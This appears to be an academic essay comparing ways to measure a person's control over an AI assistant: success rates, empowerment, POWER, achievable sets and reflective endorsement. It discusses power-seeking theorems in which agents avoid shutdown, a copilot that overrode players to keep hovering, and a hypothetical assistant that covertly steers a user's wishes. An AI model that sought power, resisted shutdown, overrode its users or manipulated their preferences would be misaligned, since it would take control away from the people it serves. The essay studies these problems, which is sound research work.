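Heitzig and Potham designed the measure for an assistant that neither knows nor forms beliefs about what people want, and Guesser also breaks this assumption. If the assistant in Guesser did not know Ana's wish and chose among the outcomes at random, she would succeed about 24% of the time and her score on the four goals would be about −2.1 bits. Many real assistants do try to infer what their users want, so an auditor who applies the formula to one of them must first decide whether success through the assistant's guesses counts as the person's power.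 Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground in which the assistant learns about people's goals and weights the sum accordingly, which would make this decision unavoidable.

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version of the measure on a small grid where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. Every open cell was a possible goal, and the robot did not know which one the person wanted. It still learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way in all five training runs. But because the person was simulated, the result does not show that the measure matches anyone's real success.

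### Measuring success with real people

A success rate calculated from a model contains the model's errors. To get an independent standard, an experimenter has to let real people pursue goals and count how often they succeed.

Before collecting data, the experimenter writes down the goal family, the weights, a time limit and a test for whether the person has reached each goal. Fixing these in advance makes it harder to drop goals that turn out badly. A random draw then picks the goal for each trial in proportion to the weights. The person learns the goal and pursues it in her own way, while the assistant learns about the draw only from what she does. The share of trials in which she reaches the goal estimates the plain average.

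The standard error of a success rate p over n independent trials is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 0.9 over 200 trials, this is about 0.021, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.86 to 0.94. But repeated trials by the same person are not independent. If 20 people complete ten trials each and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises to about 0.035.

Scoring with ζ = 2, which squares the success rate for each goal, needs more trials per goal. The square of an observed rate is, on average, higher than the square of the true rate. With five trials of a goal that the person reaches half the time, the square averages 0.30 instead of 0.25. An evaluator can avoid this bias by taking all pairs of trials with the same goal and computing the share in which both succeeded.

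In Guesser, assigning Ana's goals at random lowers her success rate to about 24%, because the assistant still fulfils the wish in her diary, which matches the assigned goal one day in four. If she thinks to write the assigned goal in the diary, her rate returns to 95%. The gap between her success with her own goals and with assigned ones shows how much she depends on the assistant already knowing what she wants.

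### How the goal family and the exponent change the ranking

Suppose an experimenter compares two interfaces on four goals. With interface P, people reach two of the goals 95% of the time and the other two 50% of the time. With interface Q, they reach each goal 75% of the time.

| Scoring rule | Interface P | Interface Q |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, equal weights | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| Plain average, weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
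| Individual power with ζ = 2, equal weights | 1.20 bits | 1.17 bits |

Q wins with equal weights, but P wins if people want its two reliable goals more often. P also wins with equal weights if the exponent ζ is above about 1.7, so someone who accepts all of Heitzig and Potham's axioms but not their argument for setting ζ to 2 could still prefer Q. More data would not settle the ranking, because we have already assumed that we know every success rate exactly.

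The result also depends on how the list divides goals. If the experimenter splits each of P's two reliable goals in two, for example by listing jazz and folk music separately, P's plain average rises to 0.8 and exceeds Q's, though nobody's abilities have changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a goal family can distort the result when some goals come in more variants than others or are much broader. As one alternative, they suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. This removes the separate list, but somebody still has to decide how finely to divide the world into states, just as with empowerment.

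In Heitzig and Potham's calculation, the exponent also affects how many options an assistant should offer a person who makes mistakes. Suppose she is 20 times as likely to choose the option she wants as any particular wrong one. The best number of options is then about 19/(ζ − 1), which is 19 for ζ = 2. With 19 options, she chooses correctly only 53% of the time. An exponent of 5 would reduce the best number to about five and raise her accuracy to 83%. An assistant that maximized empowerment would keep adding options, because empowerment, unlike individual power, doesn't take her mistakes into account.

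An average can also hide how many goals benefit. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with greater average power than the other (3/4 versus 2/3), but the other action is best for two thirds of the goals they consider. A validation study should therefore report the success rate for each goal as well as the average.

### POWER and the dispute over its prior

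Turner and colleagues call their own measure POWER. It describes goals by reward functions, which assign a number to every state of the world. An agent with reward function R tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards discounted by γ. The optimal value V(s) is the total that the best possible behavior would collect starting from s. POWER averages this over a probability distribution of reward functions, called the prior:

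POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's starting state, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction at the front puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single state.

Suppose that under the prior, each state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. A free choice between two lasting outcomes gives 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. A free choice among k lasting outcomes gives k/(k + 1).

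If we treat Ana's possible results as lasting, Direct scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. Swapped also scores 0.77, because POWER assumes the best possible behavior. Turner and colleagues define a variant that uses the behavior the agent would really choose, which lowers Swapped's score to 0.41. This is worse than the 0.5 Ana would average if the house ignored her and picked outcomes at random, because pressing the button for her favorite outcome guarantees that she won't get it.

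Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment partly because empowerment can fail to measure control over what happens along the way. For example, Ana might live in one of two houses. In both, she has either a walk or a visit in the afternoon and either music or sleep in the evening. In one house her afternoon choice also fixes her evening, while in the other she makes both choices freely. If each state includes only what is happening at that time, empowerment is 1 bit for each part of the day in both houses. But some combinations, such as a walk followed by sleep, may be possible only where she chooses freely. Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment could handle such cases if it measured capacity over whole sequences of states.

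The main objection to POWER is that its result depends on the prior over goals, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If every goal in the prior rewards only the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. A critic can therefore say that the measure just reflects our assumptions about goals.

Thorstad (2024) makes a related objection in a debate about AI risk, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, most reward functions would lead an optimal agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that we learn little about real systems from this result, because designers do not choose reward functions blindly. The theorems show that any desirable reward function can be rearranged into many undesirable ones, but not which ones designers would choose. The same problem arises when POWER is the standard for human control,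 since a person's success across arbitrary rewards may be a poor guide to their success with goals that people have.

Turner and colleagues have a partial answer. They start with a prior and consider all its rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to different states. Suppose one state offers a copy of another state's options plus some extra ones. Then at least as many rearrangements give the state with more options greater POWER as give it less. This result holds for any original prior, but it counts every rearrangement equally, and Turner and colleagues admit that some may be more likely than others in practice.

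*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends the idea with weaker assumptions. Tarsney requires a prior over goals that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no region of possible goals and gives no weight to agents that are indifferent to everything. He compares situations by the outcome probabilities an agent can produce in each. If one situation allows everything that another allows and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it, whatever the other details of the prior. If it extends the range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

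Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney's comparison often gives no answer. P gives people a 95% chance at two goals and Q gives them a 75% chance at the other two. Neither can match the other's chances, so neither range contains the other. Tarsney concludes that options cannot always be ranked by power without substantive information about the agent's goals.

He also points out that "power" can mean the ability to get what one desires or the ability to bring about outcomes in general. Predicting an unknown AI system requires the general meaning, and treating all outcomes alike is reasonable when we don't know the system's goals. But we know a good deal about people's goals. Ana is more likely to want an afternoon walk than a broken hip. A standard of human control should use a prior that reflects this knowledge, so the objection counts against giving every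 state an equal chance of reward. The objection is weaker against a stated family of human goals, but the experimenter still has to defend the weights assigned to them.

### Subtracting success that would have come anyway

If music plays on 80% of evenings no matter what Ana does, she will get music on 80% of the evenings when she wants it. Her success rate will look good even though she has no control over the music. Jenkins and Ward's participants mistook their own frequent success for control.

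POWER counts success that would happen whatever the person does, which is why a dead end still scores 1/2. Individual power excludes such success only in some cases. If one outcome always occurs and Ana's goals exclude one another, she attains one goal and gets log₂ 1 = 0 bits, which is correct because she has no control over the outcome. But if the family of goals includes a warm house, a quiet street and a stocked fridge, and Ana has all three every day whatever she does, the formula gives her log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, for things she does not control. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version avoids this by requiring every possible course of events to satisfy exactly one goal.

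A more direct remedy is to subtract the success that occurs under a default input:

Corrected success = Σ over goals g of w(g) × [P(g comes about | the person pursues g) − P(g comes about | default input)]

The default input is whatever the experimenter sends in place of the person's own action. It could be no action, a fixed button or a random one. Ana must press something every day, so a random button is a natural choice. The replaced-input test already sends random signals on some days, so the experimenter only has to record her goal on those days too. The table shows the results for her own goals.

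| Arrangement | Success with her own press | Success with a random press | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.675 |
| Swapped | 0 | 0.225 | −0.225 |
| Guesser | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Lights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.675 |

The correction gives Guesser a score of zero because the assistant delivers what Ana wants whichever signal it receives. It gives Swapped a negative score because Ana would do better pressing at random than trusting the labels. However, the correction requires a larger experiment and makes the result less precise. With 200 trials of each kind in Direct, the corrected score has a standard error of about 0.036.

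The choice of default can change how much control a person appears to have. Suppose the assistant plays music whenever nobody presses a button. If the default is no press, Ana's control over music will look small, because music would have played anyway. It will look larger if the default is the sleep button. The experimenter should therefore choose the default before the study and explain why it represents what would happen without the person's choice.

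The correction also brings success closer to causal influence, since both compare her own signal with one set from outside. Voting theorists similarly distinguish being on the winning side from deciding the vote. With the correction, a disabled person with an excellent carer can have a success rate of zero while getting nearly everything she wants. If her surroundings already fulfil 95% of her wishes, her corrected rate can be at most 0.05, however much freedom she has. Reporting the raw and corrected rates together is better than using either one alone to measure how well she lives.

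### Assigned goals and the goals people hold

User studies of AI tools often give participants a task and score whether they complete it. This makes random assignment practical, but a person may behave differently when the goal is her own. Ana might give up quickly on an assigned walk but work hard to arrange a visit from her sister. She may also know much less about how to reach an unfamiliar goal than her usual ones. Her success on assigned goals can therefore understate her success in everyday life.

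People tend to stop pursuing goals they expect to fail at, so asking Ana each morning what she wants and checking in the evening whether it happened can overstate her control. Suppose only the music and sleep buttons work, and the assistant has spent months encouraging her to want music and sleep. Her success rate will be 0.9 on her own goals, but 0.45 if all four goals are assigned equally often. Her own reports would not show the loss of visits and walks, because she no longer tries to have them.

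Testing her on assigned goals reveals this loss because the family of goals still includes the ones she gave up. A low score can therefore show that her wishes have adapted to a narrow set of possibilities. The test does not detect steering in the original Shaped arrangement, where all four buttons work and she succeeds 90% of the time whichever goal she pursues, so a high score can't show that her wishes are her own.

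Another reason Heitzig and Potham consider possible goals instead of current ones is that people change their minds. A house that serves only Ana's current wishes may leave her without options when they change. This supports assigning her other goals only to the extent that she might plausibly adopt them. An experimenter could interview many people in similar circumstances, include goals that some of them have had, and weight these by how common they are. The set of goals would then cover more than Ana's present wishes without giving much weight to things that hardly anyone wants.

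Testing one goal at a time leaves out conflicts between goals. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) repeats the general point that agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of the rest. A participant whose only assigned goal is a visit with her sister may succeed by calling her sister away from work, which she would never do in ordinary life. Adding conditions to the goal, such as that her sister miss no work, would bring the test closer to what she could achieve while respecting her other commitments.

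Some goals also concern how an outcome comes about. Ana may want to choose her own music, and in Guesser she cannot, even when the assistant plays what she would have chosen. If the family of goals includes only music, walks, visits and sleep, that evening counts as a success. Heitzig and Potham's definition can include the goal of choosing for herself only if the description of the state records who made the choice.

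## The size of the achievable set as the standard

A success rate depends on a list of goals and a weight for each one, and people can reasonably disagree about both. Counting the outcomes a person can bring about requires no weights and no guess about what she wants. The count also includes options she never uses. Suppose Ana always chooses music, and the assistant in Direct disconnects the other three buttons. Her success rate on her own goals stays at 0.9. Her causal influence also stays at 0.9, because pressing the music button still makes that much difference. But the number of outcomes she can bring about falls from four to one.

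Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, objected that standard economics overlooks this kind of loss. Economists usually judge a budget set, which contains everything a consumer can afford, by the one item she picks from it. If all the other items disappeared, they would consider her just as well off. Sen argued that she would have less freedom even though her choice hadn't changed, and that having a choice may matter to her for its own sake. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, gives one reason it might matter, which is that choosing a job or a present expresses what a person cares about only if she could have chosen something else.

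Since few actions work every time, the definition needs a threshold, q:

Achievable set = all outcomes s such that P(s | do(a)) ≥ q for some available action a

With q = 0.9, the set has four outcomes in Direct, Swapped and Shaped, because each outcome has a button that produces it nine times in ten. In Guesser, the set has one outcome, the one Ana already wants that day, which occurs with probability 0.95 whichever button she presses. If an experimenter ignored her wish and pooled all the days, each outcome would have a probability of about 0.24, and the set would be empty. In Lights, the set contains eight light patterns but none of the four outcomes.

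The threshold q should be above one half. Otherwise a button that tossed a coin between music and a walk would put both in the set, though Ana could not choose between them. With any threshold, a small change in q can also sharply change the size of the set. In Direct, raising q from 0.9 to 0.91 empties it. With q at 0.9 and 200 trials per button, an experimenter would find all four outcomes in the set only about one time in ten, because each observed rate has a nearly even chance of falling below 0.9. An experimenter should therefore report the count at several thresholds.

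### Why three axioms lead to counting

Economists and philosophers have debated since the 1990s how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) began this debate with a theorem based on three axioms:

- **No choice:** any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom.
- **More choice:** two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank, and neither does removing an option they share.

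Together, these axioms imply that sets can only be ranked by counting their options. For example, {visit} and {music} offer equal freedom by the no-choice axiom, and they still do after a walk is added to each, so {visit, walk} offers as much freedom as {music, walk}. Likewise, {walk} and {sleep} offer equal freedom, so adding music to each shows that {music, walk} offers as much as {music, sleep}. Therefore {visit, walk} and {music, sleep} offer equal freedom. Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom.

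Under the more-choice axiom, {visit, walk} offers more freedom than {visit}. Adding music to both sets preserves that ranking, so {visit, walk, music} offers more freedom than {visit, music}. Since all pairs offer equal freedom, any set of three options offers more than any pair. The same step works for larger sets.

Pattanaik and Xu called the result naive and, according to *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004), took it as a reason to reject or weaken some of the axioms. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) investigates which axiom is responsible. Foster allows a new option to leave freedom unchanged, and he drops the part of independence that concerns removing options. The only remaining rankings are still based on the number of options, though they may ignore increases beyond some maximum. The no-choice axiom, which treats having only one good option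 as no freer than having only one bad option, is therefore mainly responsible for the result.

Foster also notes an objection by the economist Walter Bossert that the theorem assumes people have complete control over which option they get. A threshold forces uncertain outcomes into this framework by treating each one as either available or unavailable. Foster suggests a smoother version in which options can belong to a set to some degree v between 0 and 1:

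Freedom = Σ over options of f(v)

Here f rises from 0 to 1. He conjectures, but does not prove, that similar axioms would lead to this formula. Suppose v is the highest probability with which Ana can bring about an outcome. If f squares v, Direct scores 4 × 0.81 = 3.24, and the score does not jump when v crosses 0.9. Heitzig and Potham's individual power is the logarithm of a similar sum, but their probabilities depend on what the person would actually do.

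### Terrible options and uncertain wants

Sen's best-known objection to counting is that it ignores the quality of the options. In an example Foster bases on Sen's work, one set contains a "great", a "terrific" and a "wonderful" option, and another contains a "bad", an "awful" and a "dismal" one. Counting ranks the two sets equally, and it ranks the second set above the "great" option alone. In Ana's house, three buttons that set off the fire alarm, flood the kitchen and lock the front door would count for more than one button that brings her sister to visit.

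Economists usually fix this by ranking each set by its best option. Terrible options then no longer raise a set's rank, but the ranking also ignores every other option the person doesn't use. If Ana always wants music, disconnecting the other buttons doesn't change her set's rank, even though counting options was meant to detect that loss.

In 1979, the economist David Kreps gave a reason to value some options a person never uses, without counting every option equally. People often have to choose a set of options before they know what they will want. Suppose Ana must decide in the morning which two buttons will work in the evening. If she is energetic by then, she will most want a visit, then a walk, then music, then sleep. If she is tired, the order will be reversed. The visit and sleep buttons guarantee her favorite outcome either way, while the walk and music buttons guarantee only her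 second choice.

Both pairs score 2 on a plain count. Foster proposes counting every outcome that the set can match or beat under every ranking the person might turn out to have. The visit and sleep pair then scores 4, because it always contains the best outcome. The walk and music pair scores 2, because it can't match a visit when she is energetic or sleep when she is tired.

Foster's score depends only on the best option if Ana can have just one ranking of the options, and it equals the number of options if she could have any conceivable ranking. Counting options is therefore less neutral than it looks, because it assumes Ana might come to want anything, including a flooded kitchen.

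Kenneth Arrow went further in 1995 by assigning a probability to each possible preference and averaging the value of the best option across them. Turner and colleagues' POWER is an average of the same kind. This repair requires weights for possible preferences, just as measuring success across goals does. The measure must also account for people who stop wanting what they can't have.

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the philosopher Ian Carter defends a measure of freedom that doesn't depend on preferences. He argues that freedom is valuable apart from the value of any particular option, partly because we don't know which options will turn out to matter. We therefore have reason to care how much freedom a person has overall. Van Hees similarly holds that preferences affect how valuable someone's freedom is, but not how much of it she has.

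Sen's alternative is the capability set, the combinations of things a person could choose to do or be, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. He accepts that how much freedom a person has and how important that freedom is are separate questions. But he argues that combining different capabilities into one number requires weighting them, and that the weights are unavoidably value judgments.

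Sen's approach seems safer for checking an AI assistant. If every outcome counts, the assistant in Lights could raise Ana's count without limit by installing more switches. Carter's argument still matters because whoever writes the list of outcomes may leave out something Ana will later want.

### Near-duplicates and finer descriptions

Pattanaik and Xu used ways to travel to illustrate another problem with counting. By the no-choice axiom, a train alone offers as much freedom as a blue car alone. If we add a red car to both, the independence axiom implies that a train and a red car offer as much freedom as two cars that differ only in color, which few people would accept.

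One repair groups similar options and counts the groups. Van Hees objects that this ignores how different the groups are, so a blue train and a red bus count for as much as a blue train and a glass of red wine. But taking degrees of difference into account can lead to contradictions. Suppose a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest existing one. Van Hees shows that this rule conflicts with the no-choice axiom whenever four options are evenly spaced, as with walks of one, two, three and four hours:

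1. A one-hour walk alone and a four-hour walk alone offer equal freedom. Add a three-hour walk to each. It is further from the one-hour walk, so {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}.
2. Add a two-hour walk to both sets. It is one hour from the nearest option in each, so {1, 2, 3} still offers more than {2, 3, 4}.
3. Now start again, but add the two-hour walk before the three-hour walk. The same reasoning shows that {2, 3, 4} offers more than {1, 2, 3}.

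Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe avoid such contradictions by giving each set a number. They assign a weight to each attribute an option can have, then add up the weights of all attributes that at least one option in the set has. Suppose being a train and being a car each have a weight of 1, while being red and being blue each have a weight of 0.1. A gray train and a red car then score 2.1, while a red car and a blue car score 1.2. This matches most people's judgment, but only because we chose weights that treat color as unimportant. Van Hees notes that Carter denies that diversity should play this separate role in measuring freedom.

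In 1996, the philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed measuring a person's freedom by the entropy of the probabilities with which she chooses her options. Options that nobody would choose then add nothing, but near-duplicates still add something. If Ana takes the train for half of her trips and the red car for the other half, the entropy is 1 bit. If she gets a blue car and uses it for half of her car trips, the entropy rises to 1.5 bits, unless we decide beforehand that the two cars are the same option. The measure also depends on her habits. If she always chooses music, the entropy is zero, and so is her effective empowerment.

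A finer description of outcomes can multiply the count even when a person gains no new options. If Ana can have a chair placed anywhere in a room four meters square, dividing the floor into one-meter squares gives 16 possible positions. Ten-centimeter squares give 1,600, and one-centimeter squares give 160,000. Recording which of four directions the chair faces would multiply each number by four.

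Refining only part of the description can change which room scores higher, though using the same finer grid for every room would not. Suppose the room also has a lamp that is either on or off. With one-meter squares, Ana can produce 16 × 2 = 32 results. The assistant then bolts the chair to the floor and replaces the lamp's switch with a dimmer that has 100 settings. Her count rises to 100 if we record every setting but falls to 2 if we record only whether the lamp is on, so an auditor could report either a large gain or a large loss from the same changes.

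### When empowerment is the logarithm of the count

In a deterministic world, each action leads to one outcome for certain. Mutual information is symmetric, so we can write it as H(S) − H(S | A), the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. In this world, nothing remains, so the mutual information is just H(S). This is largest when Ana chooses her actions so that all K achievable outcomes are equally likely:

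Empowerment = log₂ K

The open grid and Lights both follow this rule. Comparing empowerment with the achievable set in a deterministic simulation therefore tests only the arithmetic. If the two rank any situations differently, either the calculations used different actions, horizons or outcome descriptions, or one of them contains a mistake.

Noise separates them, as the following panels show. On each panel, every button has its own outcome.

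| Panel | Achievable outcomes at q = 0.9 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 buttons that work 90% of the time and otherwise do nothing | 4 | 1.80 bits |
| 4 buttons that work 90% of the time and otherwise bring one of the other three outcomes at random | 4 | 1.37 bits |
| 4 buttons that work 89% of the time and otherwise do nothing | 0 | 1.78 bits |
| 1,024 buttons that work 20% of the time and otherwise do nothing | 0 | 2.00 bits |

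The count doesn't depend on what happens when a button fails. Empowerment is lower when a failure looks like the result of a different button, because the observer can then infer the wrong button. Empowerment also changes gradually with reliability, so a drop from 90% to 89% hardly affects it. But many weak effects can add up to high empowerment. The panel with 1,024 buttons has the highest empowerment in the table, although Ana would fail to get what she wanted four times out of five.

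Noise also limits how much finer descriptions raise empowerment. Suppose the chair lands near its target with a typical error of two centimeters in each direction. With ten-centimeter squares, Ana can still reach all 1,600 positions at least 90% of the time, and her empowerment is about 10.4 bits. With one-centimeter squares, she can't reach any position that reliably, so the count drops to zero. Her empowerment rises only to about 11 bits and then levels off, because an observer can't tell apart targets closer together than the error.

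When the two measures disagree, either could be wrong. The count seems closer to real control for the 1,024 buttons, and empowerment seems closer for the four buttons that work 89% of the time. An experimenter who treats the count as ground truth needs a reason for the threshold that does not come from either measure, such as how often a person can tolerate failing.

The count is easy to measure in real trials for a single press, because the replaced-input test can cover every button. But over ten days, Ana has 4¹⁰ possible sequences of presses. That is more than a million, too many to test, so the experimenter has to test a sample or use a model, and a model may contain the same errors as the estimate of empowerment.

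### Options that close when a person commits

Once Ana presses the visit button and her sister sets out, Ana can no longer have a walk, music or sleep that evening. Her achievable set has shrunk from four outcomes to one because she has exercised her control. An assistant that tried to keep the set as large as possible would have a reason to stop her from pressing the button.

A version of this problem appeared in a user study with Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. *AvE* trained a software copilot to share the controls with human players. The copilot was rewarded for doing well in the game and also for a simple quantity inspired by empowerment, since a stable craft was expected to be easier to control. With a suitable weight on this second reward, the copilot helped people land. When the weight was too high, it tended to override the player and hover. Landing removes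 almost all of the directions in which a hovering craft can still move.

Defenders of empowerment reply that the copilot's horizon was too short. Over a long enough horizon, landing would keep more options open than hovering, because a real craft that kept hovering would run out of fuel and crash, while a pilot who landed safely could go on to do many other things. They add that the copilot worked well with the right weight on empowerment. But a long horizon brings back the problem of the assistant that saves a person's money and never lets her spend it.

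A longer horizon can explain why the pilot should land, but not why she should land now. As long as she has enough fuel to land later, waiting keeps all her options open, including landing. A copilot that maximized the size of the achievable set would have no reason to land before the last safe moment, even if the pilot wanted to land immediately. Kreps's account is more helpful here because flexibility has value in it only while people are uncertain about what they will want. Once the pilot has decided to land, keeping other options open has little value to her. But the copilot has to know that she has decided, and it can't learn this from the size of the set alone.

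Sen suggests a way to record the difference between giving up options and losing them. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the one who is fasting could have eaten. Sen therefore describes an outcome together with the set from which the person chose it. In Ana's case, an auditor would have to measure the set before she chooses, and would then record "a visit, chosen from four outcomes" rather than only that one outcome is left. If the assistant had disconnected the other buttons that morning, the record would be "a visit, chosen from one outcome".

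Empowerment and the size of the achievable set both fall when the craft lands, so they could agree perfectly while the copilot kept the pilot hovering against her will. Comparing them would not reveal the problem.

### What a person can reach and what she knows how to reach

The achievable set gives Ana full credit in Swapped, just as a success rate calculated from the best possible behavior would, because the set's definition requires only that a suitable action exist.

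To measure what she knows how to reach, we can replace "some available action" with what she does when she tries:

Known achievable set = all outcomes g such that P(g | the person tries to bring about g) ≥ q

At q = 0.9, Direct and Shaped still have four outcomes, while Swapped has none. The experimenter can measure this by asking Ana to bring about each outcome in turn, as in the success test, but with a threshold instead of an average. Comparing the two sets helps the assistant decide whether to relabel the buttons. It should do so if Ana could reach four outcomes but knows how to reach none. New labels won't help if neither set contains any of the four, as in Lights.

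The difference also depends on how much time she has. Ana cannot reliably get a walk today in Swapped. But if she presses each button once over four days, she will get a walk on one of those days with probability 0.9, even if she knows nothing about the wiring. So a walk is within her known achievable set over four days, provided she thinks of this plan. Trying every code on a safe with a million possible codes would take far too long.

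Physical disability and weakness of will, as well as lack of knowledge, can keep a person from using an option she supposedly has. Sen points out that two people with identical bicycles can differ greatly in their ability to move about if one of them is disabled. A list of the equipment in Ana's house would miss this, so the available actions must be ones she can physically perform. Weakness of will is harder to include. According to *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), Côté argues that existing measures treat options as either perfectly accessible or completely inaccessible, and that they should allow for degrees in between. Ana might know exactly which button brings a walk and still be unable to make herself press it on most winter evenings. A test that replaces her press with a random signal would put the walk in her achievable set, while a test in which she is asked to take a walk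 might not.

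## Reflective endorsement by the person as the standard

None of the first three standards depends on how a person came to want what she wants. Shaped scores the same as Direct on all three, even though the assistant in Shaped has spent months steering Ana's wishes. If it has taught her to prefer an evening of music to a visit from her sister, she still gets what she asks for, but the assistant has decided what that is. Many people would deny that she is in charge of her evenings. They prefer a standard based on reflective endorsement, which is a person's acceptance of a choice or arrangement after learning how it came about and thinking it over.

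Philosophers usually treat reflective endorsement as a question about autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, the ability to act and make one's desires effective, from autonomy, which concerns whether those desires are independent and authentic. By this distinction, influence, success rates and achievable sets all measure freedom, and someone could have great freedom while pursuing aims that another person instilled.

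### Frankfurt's account and two objections to it

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals because they can want to have different desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular first-order desire to move you to act. Frankfurt describes an addict who wants the drug, also wants to abstain, and wishes he would act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that "a force other than his own" moved him (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may also have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

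Ana is in a similar position on winter evenings if she wishes her desire for a walk were stronger than her desire to stay in. When she presses the sleep button and falls asleep, a test that inferred her goal from her press would record a success. On Frankfurt's account, though, she did not act on the desire she wanted to act on. This matters in practice because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains, we have good reason to respect a decision that fits a person's values, even if we would have decided differently, but less reason to respect one that goes against the person's better judgment.

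Endorsing a desire is harder to define. If it means admitting that the desire is part of you, an addict can endorse his craving. If it means approving of the desire, the test is too strict, because people have many traits that are fully their own but that they don't approve of. Ana may therefore answer "Is this wish really yours?" differently from "Are you glad you have it?"

One objection to Frankfurt's account is that it leads to an infinite regress. If a desire needs a second-order volition to count as the person's own, the second-order volition seems to need a third-order one, and so on. Frankfurt first replied that the series can end in a decisive commitment, which a person makes without reservation and with no reason to go on deliberating. He later appealed to a person's satisfaction with her motives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes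 as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". According to *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation*, Sarah Buss and Peter Railton think the regress shows that we should stop explaining autonomy by deliberation or endorsement. In reply, the paper bases autonomy on a person's nature as a rational, reflective being.

The other objection is that a manipulator, such as a hypnotist, could implant the second-order volition along with the desire. Frankfurt's account depends only on how a person's attitudes fit together now, so it can't distinguish the manipulator's victim from someone who reached the same attitudes unaided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that accounts of this type also count an addict as autonomous if he doesn't object to his addiction.

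For measurement purposes alone, the regress is a smaller problem than manipulation. Every interview has to stop somewhere, and an interviewer can check whether another round of questions changes the answer. But a skilled hypnotist leaves people decisive, satisfied and consistent, so more questions of the same kind would not expose the manipulation. If the assistant in Shaped did its work well, Ana would pass every test that Frankfurt proposed.

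A person can also endorse the wrong desire on reflection. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman imagines a woman raised to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Frankfurt's account gives priority to the wish to obey because it is of a higher order. Friedman argues that the woman may be more autonomous if she acts on her reluctance and revises the wish. An interviewer should therefore record Ana's everyday complaints as well as her considered opinion, since the steering may not have affected the complaints.

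### The history of a desire

In his 1991 reply to the manipulation problem, John Christman makes a person's history part of the definition of autonomy. Whether she is autonomous with respect to a desire depends on how she acquired it, so a brainwashed person is not autonomous with respect to the desires the brainwashing produced. This definition gives the right answer in Shaped, even though Ana's present attitudes look the same there as in Direct.

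Taking a desire's history into account also raises difficulties. A person can endorse a desire but not the way she acquired it, like an adult who loves the piano but resents her parents for forcing her to practice. She can also freely choose to give up some of her autonomy, so a sound history doesn't guarantee that she is still autonomous. And every desire has causes outside the person, so the account must distinguish acceptable influences from unacceptable ones.

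The philosopher Jon Elster studied a kind of influence that needs no manipulator. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he believes they are out of reach, not because of how they taste. Elster calls this new preference an adaptive preference. He thinks adaptive preferences undermine autonomy, unlike character planning, in which a person knows her options are limited and deliberately cultivates wishes she can fulfil.

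Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never found a sound way to distinguish adaptive preferences from character planning. Calling only one of them "causal" doesn't distinguish them, because both have causes. Calling one "unconscious" doesn't help either, since people become hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy. Friedman's example raises a problem for the idea that higher-order preferences guide character planning. Colburn proposes instead that adaptive preferences always involve covert influence and character planning never does. A preference is covertly influenced when the person is necessarily unaware of its explanation.

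Suppose Ana has a bad hip and decides to learn to enjoy music because she can no longer take long walks. She can state this reason openly and go on enjoying the music. Now suppose instead that the walk button has never worked, and Ana has come to think walks are dull without noticing why. She could have the same wishes in both cases and fulfill them equally well. One way to distinguish the cases is to tell her about the button, because she may no longer think walks are dull once she knows where that opinion came from. Colburn's distinction is therefore a reason to disclose influences before asking for endorsement. The disclosure has to cover missing options as well as deliberate persuasion.

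### Endorsement in the five arrangements

The other standards give each arrangement a number based on how the house works. Endorsement also depends on Ana, so two people in the same house could answer differently. The table shows what she would learn in each case and what her answer would depend on.

| Arrangement | What Ana learns | What her answer turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The buttons do what their labels promise nine times in ten. | There is no hidden influence to reject. |
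| Swapped | The labels are wrong. | She can endorse her wishes and still reject the wiring. |
| Guesser | The buttons are dead, and the assistant acts on her diary. | Whether she accepts the delegation |
| Lights | She controls only the lights. | Whether she minds having no say over the four outcomes |
| Shaped | The assistant spent months steering what she wants. | Whether she accepts the steering |

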